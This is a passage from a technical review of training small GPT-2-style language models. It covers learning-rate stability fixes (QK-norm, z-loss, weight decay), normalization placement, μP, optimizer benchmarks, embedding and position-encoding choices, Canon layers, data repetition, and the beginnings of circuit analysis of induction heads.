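L(η) is the final validation loss at peak learning rate η, L* is the lowest loss at any of the rates tested, and L₀ is the loss before training, which caps the penalty for a run that diverges. The seven rates were 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3.

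Suppose a model reaches losses of 3.4, 3.3, 3.3, 3.4 and 3.6 at the five lowest learning rates and diverges at the other two. With Wortsman and colleagues' vocabulary of 32,101 tokens, L₀ is about 10.38, so each diverged run adds 7.08 to the sum, while the other five add a total of 0.5. The sensitivity S is 14.66 / 7, or 2.09, and 97 per cent of it comes from the diverged runs. When runs diverge, S is therefore mostly a count of failures, and a low S doesn't imply a low loss. S also depends on which rates the experimenter tries. *LayerRoPE* (2026) uses the same formula with different ranges of rates, so its values aren't comparable with those of Wortsman and colleagues.

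In experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, larger models were more sensitive to the learning rate. Sensitivity rose faster when they added layers at a fixed width than when they widened a six-layer model.

### Growing attention logits

Teams training very large models had reported two kinds of divergence that did not appear in small models with the same settings. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced both in small models by raising the learning rate, so researchers can study them without much compute.

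One of them starts in the attention heads. Attention logits, the scores that enter the softmax, are given by qᵢ·kⱼ / √d. They depend on both the query and key matrices, so doubling both matrices quadruples the logits. At high learning rates, the queries and keys grow longer during training, and the logits grow with them.

Suppose a head is choosing between two positions whose logits differ by 20. The position with the smaller logit gets a weight of

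1 / (1 + e²⁰) ≈ 0.000000002

or about 2 in a billion. The derivative of a softmax weight a with respect to its own logit is a(1 − a), which here is also about 2 in a billion. With a gap of 2, the weight would be 0.12 and the derivative 0.10, some 50 million times larger. The head therefore puts all its attention on one position and receives almost no signal about whether another would be better. Adam normally compensates for small gradients by dividing by √v, but it can't do so for gradients far below ε.

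Every run whose largest attention logit exceeded 10,000 diverged. Wortsman and colleagues fitted a curve to the largest logit in models of increasing size and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed this threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. They then trained that model, and it diverged.

The remedy, query-key normalization (QK-norm), applies layer normalization to each query and key before taking their dot product. Without learned rescaling, a normalized vector with 64 entries has length √64 = 8. The dot product of two such vectors is between −64 and 64, and dividing by √64 gives a logit between −8 and 8, so two logits differ by at most 16. Learned scales can widen this range, but the length of the raw queries and keys no longer affects the logits. With QK-norm, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3. Sensitivity to the learning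 rate still rose with model size, but from a much lower level.

### Diverging output logits

The second divergence occurs at the output, usually late in training. The model turns its logits yᵢ into probabilities pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(yⱼ) over the vocabulary. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does not stop all the logits from drifting together. In a 2.4-million-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.1, the logits became very negative and training diverged. Rounding may contribute, because the 16-bit format used in these runs can represent only multiples of 4 between 512 and 1,024.

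The remedy adds a small penalty, the z-loss:

0.0001 × (ln Z)²

The penalty grows from a negligible 0.0001 nats when ln Z is −1 to 1 nat when ln Z is −100, and its gradient pushes the logits back up. Wortsman and colleagues saw this instability at every size in models trained without weight decay, and the z-loss removed it. Weight decay also prevented it in their larger models.

These are slow divergences. Wortsman and colleagues did not study sudden loss spikes like those in the two outlying PolyPythias runs.

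### Normalizations that work only in combination

A model that can become unstable at both the attention heads and the output may need a fix in each place. In *Screening Is Enough*, Nakanishi (2026) trained a 45-million-parameter transformer without weight decay or gradient clipping at a learning rate of 1, a thousand times his normal rate for that size. He tried QK-norm and two changes near the output. Pre-logit normalization scales the final vector at each position to length 1. The spherical input–output scheme does the same, but also scales every token embedding to length 1 and learns one scale for the inputs and another for the logits.

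| Change to the transformer | Result at learning rate 1 |
|---|---|
| None | Diverged |
| QK-norm | Diverged |
| Pre-logit normalization | Diverged |
| Spherical input–output scheme | Diverged |
| QK-norm and pre-logit normalization | Stable |
| QK-norm and spherical input–output scheme | Stable |
| Either stable pair, without the usual normalization at the start of each layer | Diverged |

Someone testing one change at a time would have rejected all three. The two instabilities could explain this pattern, since each stable pair limits both the attention logits and the output. This explanation is a guess, though, because Nakanishi compared the runs by their gradient norms. Each row reports one run of 16,384 steps (the last row reports one per pair), and "stable" means only that the run finished without diverging. In Nakanishi's own architecture, which replaces softmax attention, adding the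 usual normalization at the start of each layer made training diverge, so the recipe doesn't carry over unchanged to other designs.

### Weight decay changes the effective learning rate

Normalization also changes what a learning rate means. Suppose a layer normalizes the output of a weight matrix W. Making W ten times larger then has no effect on the result, but a step of the same size now turns W through only about a tenth of the angle. This suggests measuring the step against the size of the weights:

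effective learning rate = η / ‖W‖

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W.

This argument isn't exact for many parts of a transformer, so Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested it in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026). They trained a 124-million-parameter model with four very different learning-rate schedules, rescaling the weights at each step so that the effective rate was the same in all four runs. The loss curves differed from the reference run by only 0.0018 to 0.0026 on average. In each of 26 such comparisons, which covered several architectures and optimizers and models of up to 1 billion parameters, the average difference was below 0.005.

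For comparison, changing only the initial weights moved the loss curve of the 124-million-parameter model by 0.011 on average, and changing only the data order, which Thomas never varied, moved it by 0.016.

Weight decay works largely through the effective learning rate. Liu and colleagues trained one model with a decay of 0.1 and another with none, adjusting only the second model's learning rate to match the effective rate of the first. The two loss curves differed by 0.0048 on average. How closely the curves match depends on the architecture. Removing QK-norm raised the average difference in the four-schedule test from 0.0023 to 0.0052, and also fixing the learned scales in the other normalizations raised it to 0.018.

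A short calculation shows how decay controls the effective rate. Let U be the Adam update before multiplication by η. If U is on average perpendicular to W, one step changes ‖W‖² by about

−2ηλ‖W‖² + η²‖U‖²

The weights stop growing or shrinking when growth from the updates balances shrinkage from weight decay. The size of each step relative to the weights is then η‖U‖ / ‖W‖ = √(2ηλ). Doubling the learning rate η therefore has the same effect on relative step size as doubling the weight decay λ, so tuning one partly tunes the other. If decay is separate from the learning rate, the relative step size at balance no longer depends on η, which probably explains why separate decay made models less sensitive to the learning rate. Reaching this balance can take much of a short run.

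The charts in *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, the run report for the study by Wen and colleagues, show that weight decay also tends to raise the loss early in training and lower it by the end. Liu and colleagues reproduced this delayed benefit by controlling the size of the weights directly. Smaller weights mean a higher effective learning rate, which keeps the loss noisy until the schedule lowers the rate.

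If decay is too strong, the effective rate becomes high enough to destabilize training. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, trained a 187-million-parameter transformer with decay coefficients of 0, 0.5 and 1, and saw more loss spikes with stronger decay. Their explanation starts from weights u that feed into a normalization. Multiplying u by α leaves the loss unchanged but multiplies the curvature by 1/α², so halving the weights makes the loss four times as sharply curved. Plain gradient descent is stable only if η times the curvature is at most 2, which sets a minimum size for the weights:

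‖u‖ ≥ √(ηρ / 2)

where ρ is the curvature times ‖u‖², a quantity that doesn't change when u is rescaled.

Li and colleagues tested this boundary in small image classifiers, where spikes coincided with periods when the weights were below it. Similar classifiers without normalization had no such spikes under strong weight decay. For language models, the evidence is only three transformer runs at one size, two of which used far more decay than the usual 0.1. Spikes must also have other causes, since the PolyPythias runs that spiked used the same decay as those that didn't.

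### Where to put the layer normalization

GPT-2's arrangement, with normalization at the input to each attention part and MLP, is called pre-norm. The 2017 transformer used post-norm, which normalizes the residual stream after adding the output:

pre-norm: x ← x + f(Norm(x))

post-norm: x ← Norm(x + f(x))

Pre-norm gives the gradient a path back to the first layer through additions alone, while post-norm makes it pass through a normalization at every layer, which can distort it more as the model gets deeper.

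Pre-norm is easier to tune than post-norm. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares them using random combinations of hyperparameters for models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, with 128 combinations per size for pre-norm and up to 512 for post-norm. Good settings were rarer for post-norm, even though its search was larger at two of the three sizes. Ishikawa and colleagues trained GPT-style models of widths from 256 to 4,096 and found that the curve of loss against learning rate was flatter near its minimum with pre-norm. Their test used a less common scaling of the attention logits, dividing by d instead of √d. With this scaling, QK-norm flattened the curve less than pre-norm did, and it raised the validation loss.

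Pre-norm and post-norm may differ little in their best achievable loss. In *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026), otherwise matched models reached 2.7603 with pre-norm and 2.7607 with post-norm, a gap far smaller than ordinary seed noise. When training began with a single layer block and added more over time, post-norm did better, reaching 2.7330 against 2.7658 for pre-norm. Post-norm can fail at extreme depth. In the *LayerRoPE* experiments, a 512-layer post-norm model diverged at every learning rate tried.

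The learning rate a pre-norm model tolerates can also depend on its initialization. GPT-2 scales down the initial weights of the matrices that write to the residual stream, and does so more in deeper models. In the 12-layer test in *KiteNorm* (2026), leaving out this scaling raised the loss and made the model less tolerant of high learning rates. Someone who copies GPT-2's architecture but not its initialization may therefore need a different learning rate.

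### Transferring a learning rate to a wider model

Trying seven learning rates on a large model takes a lot of compute, so builders want to find the best rate on a narrow model and reuse it. But with ordinary settings, the best rate falls as the model gets wider. One output of a matrix with n inputs is y = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. An Adam step with learning rate η moves each weight by about η. These changes tend to correlate with the inputs, so their effects add up and y can change by an amount proportional to nη. At the same learning rate, a model four times as wide then changes its outputs about four times as much at each step.

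Maximal update parametrization (μP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021, compensates for this. With Adam, it multiplies the learning rate of the matrices inside the layers by

base width / width

If a learning rate of 0.01 is best at width 256, these matrices use 0.0025 at width 1,024. The token embedding keeps its original rate because each token selects a single row, so there is no sum across the width. The full method also changes the initial output weights and divides attention logits by the head dimension d instead of √d.

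Wortsman and colleagues tested a simple version of μP that changes only the learning rates. The best learning rate stayed nearly the same as the models grew, which is the purpose of μP. But the loss did not improve and the range of usable rates did not widen, so models still needed QK-norm at high rates. Adding the rest of μP made no measurable difference at the largest model size.

Transfer can fail for several reasons. The theory behind μP describes early training, and Ishikawa and colleagues review evidence that its predictions don't always hold later. Weight decay is one likely cause. Once the weights reach the balance described above, the relative size of a step depends on the square root of ηλ. If the builder lowers η for a wide model, the correction for width therefore gradually disappears when ηλ is kept fixed, and only part of it survives when λ is kept fixed.

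The scale of the output layer also matters. When Ishikawa and colleagues trained an image classifier with μP, dividing the output by nine made the best learning rate differ between widths. This form of μP also corrects only for width, but developers usually add layers and training text at the same time as they widen a model.

Wen and colleagues instead fitted a formula for each important hyperparameter h as a function of model size N and number of training tokens D:

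h(N, D) = α N^(−A) D^(−B) + β

They fitted it to 12 combinations of size and data, with models of up to 520 million parameters. For a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best loss found in a full search. The method makes no assumptions about how the network learns, but it requires many tuned runs first.

### Do newer optimizers beat AdamW?

Many papers propose replacements for AdamW that they claim reach the same loss with half the training text or less. Wen and colleagues compared ten of these replacements with AdamW on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they tuned each optimizer separately by changing one hyperparameter at a time and keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003.

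They measured each optimizer's speedup over AdamW in tokens. For each model size, they fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the number of training tokens. If another optimizer reaches a given loss after 2 billion tokens and AdamW would need 2.6 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest, including Muon, Soap and Kron, multiply the gradient of each weight matrix by other matrices, whereas AdamW rescales every entry separately. Muon, for example, adjusts the update so that it is about equally large in every direction the matrix acts on. These optimizers were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW up to 520 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Each of their steps can take up to 10 per cent more computation, so a speedup of 1.1 may save almost no time. At 1.2 billion parameters, the model trained with Muon averaged 66.98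 per cent on ten benchmarks, compared with 67.15 per cent for the one trained with AdamW.

Much of the difference from earlier claims comes from poorly tuned baselines. Several earlier papers trained AdamW with a peak learning rate of 0.0006, taken from the GPT-3 recipe. For a model of about 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a gain as many papers claimed for a new optimizer. Sophia's developers did tune AdamW's learning rate, but their program did not fully shuffle the training text, which lowered the best learning rate for AdamW. With proper shuffling, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia below 500 million parameters.

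A badly chosen learning rate can also hide a real gain. The optimizer Soap beat another, Mars, on a 520-million-parameter model trained on eight times the usual amount of text. At twice its best learning rate, Soap lost its whole advantage, even though training remained stable. Using the same settings for every optimizer doesn't solve the problem, because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of its averaged gradient.

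The ranking also depends on the length of training. Muon was the best of the matrix-based optimizers at up to four times the usual 20 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times.

The study's own weak point is its threshold of 0.003, which is well below the seed noise in Thomas's runs. Some settings may have been accepted by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a 1.3x speedup that appears at several model sizes and amounts of data.

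Batch size limits how far the results apply to a builder with one graphics card. A benchmark by Semenov and colleagues ranked Mars above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, because Semenov's most thoroughly tuned runs used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while their own used at least 400,000. Mars reduces the noise in the gradient, which helps most when batches are small. Thomas's batches had 98,304 tokens, so Semenov's ranking may be the better guide for a set-up like his.

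## Changes to the architecture and the training data

Someone designing a model with a fixed number of parameters can use them for more layers, wider layers or a larger vocabulary. These choices affect both what the model can compute and how easily it trains, so two designs of the same size can perform differently even when each is trained at its best learning rate.

### Depth, width and heads

In a GPT-2-style layer of width d, the attention part has about 4d² parameters and the MLP about 8d². A model with L layers therefore has roughly

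N ≈ 12 L d²

parameters outside the embeddings. Twelve layers of width 768, three layers of width 1,536 and 48 layers of width 384 all come to about 85 million. A deeper model can carry out more steps in sequence, because each layer works on the results of earlier ones. The usual induction mechanism, for example, needs two layers, however wide they are. A wider model has more room in the residual stream and more neurons working in parallel. Eldan and Li's story models fit this picture: width seemed to matter more for factual knowledge, and depth for keeping track of the context.

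Whether two designs are the same size depends on whether embedding parameters are counted. With GPT-2's vocabulary, doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 also doubles the embedding table, from 38.6 to 77.2 million parameters. Keeping the total the same would require removing 38.6 million parameters from the layers.

Changing the number of heads usually leaves the number of weights the same. GPT-2 small splits its 768 dimensions among 12 heads of 64, and six heads of 128 would have just as many weights. More heads give the model more separate attention patterns, but each pattern is simpler. The score between two positions is xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ, and with 64-dimensional heads the matrix W_Qᵀ W_K has rank at most 64, so each head can compare positions along only 64 directions. Thomas's short runs with one head and with twelve gave results too close to show that the extra patterns helped.

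### Vocabulary and embeddings

A larger vocabulary makes the embedding table bigger without adding anything to the layers, which matters most in small models. Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Design and Analysis of few Million Parameter Transformer-based Language Models*, looked for the best design under 28 million parameters, using text from Simple English Wikipedia, an encyclopedia in basic English. They settled on 8 layers, a width of 512, 8 heads and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. Without biases and normalizations, the layers have 12 × 8 × 512² = 25,165,824 parameters. With the same layers, GPT-2's vocabulary would give a very different model:

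| Vocabulary | Parameters in one table | Share of model, one shared table | Share of model, two tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,048,576 | 4.0% | 7.7% |
| 50,257 | 25,731,584 | 50.6% | 67.2% |

With two embedding tables, the larger vocabulary would increase the model's size from 27 to 77 million parameters. Many of the added rows would also get little training, because an input embedding gets a gradient only when its token appears. Hsiao and Dutta chose a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens because only 2,206 words occurred more than 500 times in their text.

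A small vocabulary cuts text into more tokens, so less text fits in the context. In a four-layer model, Hsiao and Dutta found that larger vocabularies tended to give a higher training loss. But the loss is an average per token, and tokens from a larger vocabulary cover more text, so a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean worse predictions. Suppose a passage takes 400 tokens with a small vocabulary, at a loss of 2.0 nats per token, and 250 tokens with a large one, at 3.0. The total losses are 800 and 750 nats, so the model with the large vocabulary predicts the passage better. A fair comparison divides the total loss by the number of characters or bytes.

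Using one matrix for both input and output halves the number of parameters in the token tables. However, a token's input vector describes what it contributes to the context, while its output vector describes the contexts in which it comes next. In a model with one shared table and no layers, the score for token b after token a would be the dot product of their vectors, e_b·e_a, which is also the score for a after b. "York New" would therefore score as high as "New York". The layers of a real model with a shared table have to undo this symmetry.

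Sebastian Raschka, whose book Thomas followed, had found that sharing weights made models worse, and Thomas got the same result. But he compared a 124-million-parameter model that shared weights with a 163-million-parameter model that didn't, so his run can't separate the effect of sharing from the effect of having fewer parameters.

Factorizing the table, which means replacing a V × d matrix with the product of a V × r and an r × d matrix, also saves parameters. For GPT-2 small with r = 128, this cuts the table from 38.6 to 6.5 million parameters. When Thomas factorized both the input and output tables, the loss rose by about 0.07, 0.10 and 0.14 in three tests. Factorizing only the input table lowered the loss, which surprised him. This fits the argument against sharing, since the output table seems to need more capacity than the input table.

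The layers may also have more parameters than they need. *Leveraging Low-Rank Structure for Effective Weight-Sharing in Language Models* reports that small models can share attention matrices, or even whole layers, without performing worse if small low-rank additions capture the differences between layers.

### Position encoding

GPT-2 learns one vector for each of its 1,024 positions, so it has nothing to use for position 1,025, and it has to learn separately that "two tokens back" means the same thing at position 10 and position 900. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) adds no vectors. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the position. If R(α) is a rotation by α, and ω is the rotation speed of a pair, then

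(R(iω) q) · (R(jω) k) = q · R((j − i)ω) k

so position affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens. A model with no position encoding at all (NoPE) can still get some information about order, because the first position can attend to one token, the second to two, and so on.

Hsiao and Dutta's search selected RoPE, but they judged designs by training loss, which favours designs that memorize the training text fastest. The search also selected zero dropout, which was almost inevitable because dropout makes the training text harder to fit.

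### Canon layers

RoPE tells a head how far away a token is, but the model still needs attention to copy anything from that token, even from the one immediately before. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, proposes a cheaper route called a Canon layer. It adds to each position a weighted sum of the vectors at that position and the three before it:

x′ₜ = xₜ + w₀ ⊙ xₜ + w₁ ⊙ xₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ xₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ xₜ₋₃

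Each w is a learned list of numbers, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. At GPT-2 small's width, one Canon layer has 4 × 768 = 3,072 weights, as many as the two normalizations in a GPT-2 layer have together. A Canon layer can go before attention, inside attention, before the MLP or inside the MLP. Allen-Zhu found that the gains from these four places add up, and that even averaging neighbours with random weights works well.

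Researchers often try to show that a design like this is better by training models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and comparing benchmark scores. Allen-Zhu found that, at that size, different initial weights or a different data order can change accuracy by 2 to 4 per cent, so a 2 per cent gain may be luck. If scores had a standard deviation of one percentage point between runs with different random seeds, detecting a true one-point gain would take about 16 runs per design. More runs would not help with tests that every model fails. One such test gives three people's birth years and then states that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. Models of this size could only guess the second group's birth years.

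Allen-Zhu argues that loss on ordinary text doesn't measure individual skills, because such text mixes many of them. For example, Mamba models, which replace attention with a fixed-size running summary, often reach a low loss early by memorizing but reason poorly.

He therefore trained models on five artificial tasks, each meant to isolate one skill:

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
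| Depo | Follow a chain of links from one item to the next, k links on |
| Brevo | List everything an item depends on, in a valid order |
| Capo | Store facts from invented biographies, each shown 100 times |
| Mano | Work out an arithmetic expression modulo 23 |
| Lano | Learn a language with nested structure |

The model has to answer without writing out any steps. In the Depo task, if 4 leads to 9, 9 to 2 and 2 to 7, the number three links from 4 is 7. In the Mano task, which uses arithmetic modulo 23, (5 × 7) + (3 − 9) is 29, so the answer is 6. A program can generate unlimited examples at every level of difficulty, which lets models the size of GPT-2 small learn skills that they would not learn from ordinary text.

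On these tasks, Canon layers increased the depth of reasoning by 200 to 400 per cent and its breadth by about 30 per cent. NoPE models with Canon layers often matched RoPE models. The tests also changed the explanation for some earlier results. Mamba2 has a small built-in convolution that resembles a Canon layer. Removing it brought Mamba2 down to the level of a simpler design. Someone comparing only the complete models would have credited the convolution's gain to the rest of the architecture.

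Performance on artificial tasks may not predict performance on ordinary language. The tasks may even favour the Canon layer. In one version of Depo, each item's name takes five to seven tokens, so a model has to combine neighbouring tokens, as a Canon layer does, before it can follow any links.

Allen-Zhu replies that several of the patterns also appeared when he trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on real text. Canon layers again raised NoPE to the level of RoPE, and removing the convolution again hurt Mamba2. He considers the benchmarks used here too noisy to rank most designs, but differences this large can still show up. His runs with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens would be better evidence. He says that transformers with Canon layers clearly beat those without them in these runs, but he describes the results as preliminary. The evidence for Canon layers is therefore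 fairly good, but there is much less evidence that the five tasks can be used to rank other designs.

### Simple text and repeated text

Eldan and Li had earlier used artificial data for a different purpose. Their TinyStories models showed that small models trained on web text are incoherent partly because the text covers so much, not just because the models are small. The TinyStories models are fluent only on subjects the stories cover. Experiments on the dataset also need little compute. Halvdansson uses loss on TinyStories to compare changes to a GPT-2-style design, in a blog post inspired by Sean Goedecke's attempt to train the best possible model on a laptop in five minutes.

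Hsiao and Dutta wanted simple text that also contained general knowledge. They kept 52,671 encyclopedia entries, about 9.7 million words, and trained their 8-layer model for 169 passes over them, until the training loss fell below 0.1. At that loss the model gives the correct token an average probability of about 90 per cent, which it can only do by memorizing the text. It reproduced all three training entries they checked, but when they slightly reworded the openings, it did not reproduce the rest of each entry in full.

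They then split 100 entries in two and had ChatGPT reword each first half in three ways. After further training on two of the rewordings, the model continued correctly from the third for 42 of the 100 entries. This figure may be slightly too high, because they used the same 100 entries to decide when to stop training. The test also measured only a limited kind of generalization, since the model had already seen every correct continuation and only the prompt was new. The model could store facts from simple text, but its ability to retrieve them depended heavily on the wording.

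Repetition can help a model learn a task as well as memorize examples. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) found artificial tasks that models learn faster from a small repeated dataset than from a large one. In one task, the input is 20 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of six of them, which the model has to identify. A two-layer network without attention learned this in 1,500 steps from 16,384 examples, using all of them at every step. With all 1,048,576 possible inputs, it took more than 2,000 steps, and each step required 64 times as much computation, so the small dataset cut the total computation by a factor of about 100. Two-layer transformers also learned faster from less data on several tasks, although some needed a larger dataset later in training to generalize well.

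The explanation concerns how fast different layers grow. Take a single neuron

f(x) = a σ(w·x)

where w has to find the relevant inputs and a is the output weight. The gradient for w is proportional to a, so w learns slowly while a is small. A random sample of N examples contains accidental patterns with a strength of about 1/√N, or 0.008 for 16,384 examples. Because the sample stays the same, these patterns push a in the same direction at every step. Once a has grown, w learns faster.

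Liu, Goel and colleagues tested this by training on a small set with random labels, which contain no information about the task. The speedup was about as large as with real labels. The gap remained when every step used the whole dataset, so noise in the gradients can't be the cause. Better initial scales and separate learning rates for different parts of the network removed much of the gap. Repetition therefore seems to make up for badly balanced layers, and a well-tuned model gains less from it.

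Queries and keys depend on each other in the same way. The gradient of q·k with respect to q is k, so small keys slow the learning of queries, and vice versa. With QK-norm, growth in the keys no longer speeds up the learning of queries. The benefit of repetition should therefore depend on whether a model has QK-norm, and Liu, Goel and colleagues report that the effects of QK-norm on training are nuanced and need more study.

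Thomas (2026) ran a small test on ordinary text in part three of *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* He trained one model on about 6.4 billion different tokens and another twice on the same 3.2 billion. Their test losses were 3.325 and 3.326, so repeating text worked as well as adding new text. Both models beat the 3.419 he had got from one pass over 3.2 billion tokens. He later used the same extra computation to train a somewhat larger model on somewhat more text, which did better still, but the difference may be noise.

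### Why GPT-2's weights follow instructions better

Thomas ran those longer trainings to find out why OpenAI's GPT-2 small followed instructions better than any of his own models. To measure this, he trains each model further on example questions and answers until its loss on held-back examples starts to rise, and GPT-5.5 then marks its answers to new questions out of 100. He had expected models with a lower test loss to score higher. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters to his models' 163 million, and its test loss was close to that of his best models, even though the test text came from FineWeb, the web collection he had trained them on.

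| Model | Test loss | Instruction score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 3.500 | 25.66 |
| Thomas's best scorer | 3.420 | 20.25 |
| Standard amount of text | 3.419 | 17.53 |
| Same design, twice the text | 3.325 | 18.75 |
| Same design, two passes | 3.326 | 18.45 |
| Earlier model, FineWeb | 3.944 | 8.73 |
| Earlier model, FineWeb-Edu | 4.167 | 17.61 |

One possible cause was the bug that ChatGPT had flagged in his evaluation code. The test was supposed to restore the weights from before the loss rose, but his program had saved a reference to them instead of a copy, so it used the later weights (Thomas, 2026, part two of the series). After he fixed the bug, GPT-2 small was still ahead, but one of his own models rose from 14.66 to 20.72, possibly because he had also corrected its dropout setting. That model's original training had not changed, so the details of the instruction training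 can change a score by as much as the gap between GPT-2 small and his best model.

Thomas next tested whether the amount of training explained why his models scored worse than GPT-2 small. OpenAI probably used about 10 billion tokens of training text, and by one rough estimate the model went through it 42 times. Before training two models for longer, Thomas predicted that both would score better than his existing ones but still worse than GPT-2 small. They scored 0.9 to 1.2 points higher than models of the same design trained on the standard amount of text, and in a second round of marking the gains were 0.15 and 1.15. He treats differences of a point or two as noise. So far, then, more training explains a good deal of the difference in test loss but little of the difference in following instructions. A much larger increase in training could still matter, because 42 passes over 10 billion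 tokens would be about 65 times as much training as his longer runs.

Dropout was another possible explanation, since OpenAI probably used it in the original training. One model that Thomas trained with dropout scored 16.73, while a similar one without it scored 20.25. But he had also used dropout during the first model's instruction training, so the comparison mixes two effects. He later found that dropout at that stage harmed most models, including OpenAI's. He had used it there for some of his own models but not for OpenAI's, which probably gave GPT-2 an unfair advantage over those models. GPT-2 also beat the models that never had dropout, though, and this advantage can't explain that.

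Size doesn't explain the gap either. Thomas built a 446-million-parameter model in which each token uses only two of the six MLPs in a layer, so 220 million parameters are active at a time. It had a lower test loss than GPT-2 small but still scored worse on instructions.

Thomas then turned to the training text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, but never released the collection. Thomas's earlier models suggest that the kind of text matters. The one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages, scored twice as high as the one trained on general FineWeb pages, despite a worse test loss. Among his 14 FineWeb models, a lower loss tends to go with a higher instruction score (rank correlation 0.71). Adding his two FineWeb-Edu models lowers the correlation to 0.46. Test loss on FineWeb thus seems a reasonable guide for comparing models trained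 on FineWeb, but a poor one for models such as GPT-2 that were trained on other text.

Other reproductions of GPT-2 also match or beat it on some tests but not others. *gpt2-small-fineweb-edu-10b* (submarat) reports that a 124-million-parameter model trained on FineWeb-Edu beat GPT-2 on science questions but did worse on stories and encyclopedia text. *Reproducing GPT2 125M* (suzyahyah, 2025) used OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag but not on Wikipedia text or LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word. Either OpenWebText differs from OpenAI's data in ways that affect these results, or OpenAI's training differed in some other respect.

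## Tracing circuits through weights, interventions and checkpoints

Thomas compared his models with GPT-2 small by their losses and answers, which can't show how a model computes its next token. To find out, researchers look for circuits, subsets of a model's components and connections that carry out one behaviour. They identify circuits from the weights, test them by changing activations while the model runs, and track how they form across saved checkpoints.

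### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head chooses earlier positions and copies from them, two jobs that Elhage and colleagues separate by multiplying the head's matrices together in pairs:

scoreᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

The query-key product W_Qᵀ W_K determines which tokens the head attends to, and the output-value product W_O W_V determines what it adds to the residual stream from them. These products are easier to interpret than the separate matrices. For example, doubling W_Q and halving W_K leaves every attention score unchanged, so a single entry of W_Q has no fixed meaning.

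In the first layer, the residual stream contains only the embeddings. A researcher can therefore bring in the embedding matrix W_E and the unembedding matrix W_U to get two tables that relate tokens to tokens:

query-key table = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

output-value table = W_U W_O W_V W_E

Each entry in the query-key table is the score between a current token and an earlier one. Each entry in the output-value table shows how much attending to a token raises or lowers the logit of a possible next token. With GPT-2's vocabulary, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. The formulas leave out biases, normalization and position embeddings, which Elhage and colleagues treat separately.

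### Word pairs and skip patterns in one layer

A model with no layers, which can learn only word pairs such as "Barack Obama", computes its logits as W_U W_E t, where t picks out the current token. Adding one attention layer, with no MLP, gives

logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (W_U W_Oʰ W_Vʰ W_E) tⱼ

The first term still contains word-pair statistics. Each head h adds what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns made of an earlier token, the current token and the next one. In "keep … in mind", the token "in" attends to "keep", which raises the logit of "mind". Some skip-trigrams look odd because the tokenizer splits words. One head raised the logit of "nes" after "Israel … K", because Israel's parliament is called the "Knesset".

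The formula also predicts that a head will sometimes raise the logits of wrong continuations. Suppose "in" and "at" each give "keep" an attention weight of 0.5, and the output-value table adds 4 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay" when a token attends fully to "keep". The head then adds 2 to the logit of the last word in "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but also in "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". It can't favor the correct phrases because the output-value table doesn't depend on the current token. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

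Most of the heads in these models copy. If a head attends to a token, it raises the probability of the same token coming next. To detect copying without reading billions of entries, Elhage and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of the output-value table M, the numbers λ for which

M v = λ v

for some combination of tokens v. A positive λ means that attending to those tokens raises their own logits. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mainly copying. The test is imperfect, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens that it attends to.

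Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a huge linear regression. They know what every number does, but there are too many numbers for anyone to hold in mind.

### How two layers make an induction head

In a two-layer model, a second-layer head can use a first-layer head's output in its queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. In the two-layer model they studied most closely, K-composition mattered most and produced induction heads.

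Take the sequence A B … A, where the model has to predict what follows the second A.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at the position of B attends to the A just before it. It adds a vector to the stream that means "the previous token was A".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the final position computes a query from the current token, A.
3. At every earlier position, it computes a key from the "previous token" information. The key at B's position matches the query, because A came before B.
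4. The head therefore attends to B, and its output-value product raises the logit of B.

Ignoring the other terms, the score between the final position i and an earlier position j is

scoreᵢⱼ = eᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K W_O′ W_V′) eⱼ₋₁

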